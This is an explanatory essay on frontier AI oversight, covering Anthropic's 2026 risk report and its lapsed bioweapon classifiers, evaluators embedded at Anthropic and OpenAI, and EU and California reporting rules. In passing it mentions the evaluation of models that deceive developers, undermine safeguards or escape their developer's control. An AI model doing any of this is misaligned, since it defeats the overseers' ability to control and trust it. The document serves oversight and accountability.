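Anthropic had raised its risk estimate for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A practitioner's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, adds that the company still rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but with less confidence. Its best task-based tests had become too easy to show whether the newest models had passed an important threshold, since a nearly perfect score does little to rule that out.

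The report also disclosed that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were not running on some of its traffic for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, a fault that no benchmark would have found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious item in the document. Red-teamers could have shown that the classifiers were excellent, but that finding would have applied only to conversations in which the classifiers were running.

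Such reports are slow to cover new incidents. This one covered events up to 15 July and came out on 14 August. If the next edition followed three to six months later, an incident on 16 July would not appear in a report until between mid-November and mid-February. A company can report urgent matters separately, as Anthropic did with the UK incident.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, can request an outside review of the report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for this edition. He also finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the report's main threats, and he worries that a list of specific dangers can make a company feel safe from dangers that are not on the list.

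Outsiders have reviewed parts of earlier reports. METR assessed the section on automated AI research in the February 2026 edition. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR has also moved away from testing one model at a time. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of the companies' release dates.

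### Outside evaluators with desks inside

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. They had also pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In October six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools, on much the same terms as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that some of the evidence behind them could help criminals or competitors, so evaluators should see that evidence and publish their conclusions.

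OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, each of which has a narrower task.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Known size or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The company's models, incidents and safety practices | Six people |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Six people, four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given |
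| Transluce | OpenAI | Whether the company's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Not given |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four teams seem able to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily deter someone with a complaint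 about a manager.

OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Even the restricted terms give outsiders access to training records and unreleased models that they could hardly have seen a year earlier, but the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

Limits on publication matter as much as access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require redactions in certain categories of sensitive information and decides what belongs in those categories. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the company let METR state its main conclusions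 about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster.

That may well be true, and faster competition could itself be dangerous. But readers now have to trust that METR drew the right conclusion, much as readers of a company's own report have to trust the company. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and list important evidence it could not discuss.

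OpenAI's evaluators have a similar right to explain how redactions affected their work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

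These terms seem better than those OpenAI described a year earlier. Sample contracts it published in November 2025 required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing anything, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

Transluce has accepted a more awkward restriction. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce cannot publish any results about such models, which outsiders have the least chance of testing themselves. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, though outsiders might find it hard to tell whether it did.

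Outside testers have a stronger incentive to please a company to keep their access than to get paid. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew the arrangement, which no law obliges it to offer. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce takes none for this pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI offers to pay its outside testers and promises that payment never depends on the result. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

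Better access does not guarantee a better evaluation. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators also need the right expertise and methods consistent enough for their results to be compared. METR has assessed models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's involvement. This left DeepSeek with nothing to redact, but it also limited what METR could learn about DeepSeek's procedures.

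### What the law requires

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply most directly to frontier developers. Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a detailed voluntary document that the European Commission published in 2025. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million.

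| | Before or at release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks | Continue to manage those risks; report serious incidents without undue delay |
| Code of Practice | Set out a safety framework; give the EU's AI Office a report on the model; usually include independent outside evaluators | Monitor the model; keep the report up to date; make first reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
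| SB 53, for large developers | Publish a safety framework, and a report that summarises the assessment of catastrophic risks and any role for outside evaluators | Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days |

The EU's rules come closer to prescribing an order of tests. Article 55 explicitly requires adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The Code also calls for lighter evaluations at set points during development, such as after a certain amount of training. It requires outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when a company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

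SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks and to follow its own framework, but it does not list specific tests that the developer must run. Companies can therefore adopt better methods as they appear, but they can also choose undemanding ones. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum EU fine is €300 million.

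The two laws treat internal use differently. SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it, so Model 2 would not need a release report. But large developers must cover internal use in their frameworks and send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The EU's duties apply to companies that place a model on the market. They cover risks that arise during development, but may not cover a model that never leaves the company.

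Not every alarming test result would count as an incident. Under SB 53, a developer must report being deceived by its model only if the deception seriously increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The other categories of incident mostly require an injury, a death or a catastrophic harm. It is debatable whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began inside a test of something else, would qualify.

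### The effects these laws leave out

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from a cause the law lists, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. If 100 hospitals used the health chatbot and each recorded 40 dangerous errors a year, the 4,000 errors would not meet this definition, because each would be a separate incident and bad medical advice is not a listed cause.

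The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes large-scale harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks but have considerable freedom in deciding which ones to identify. A developer could probably satisfy the Code without studying whether its model makes pupils learn less or puts nurses out of work.

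Other parts of the AI Act fill some of these gaps. Article 27 will require a public hospital to assess the risks a high-risk system poses to the rights of the people it affects. Developers of general-purpose models must document the models' estimated energy use for the authorities. Neither law requires a frontier developer to report what it pays the people who label its data, and Reuel and colleagues found that developers seldom cover this subject voluntarily.
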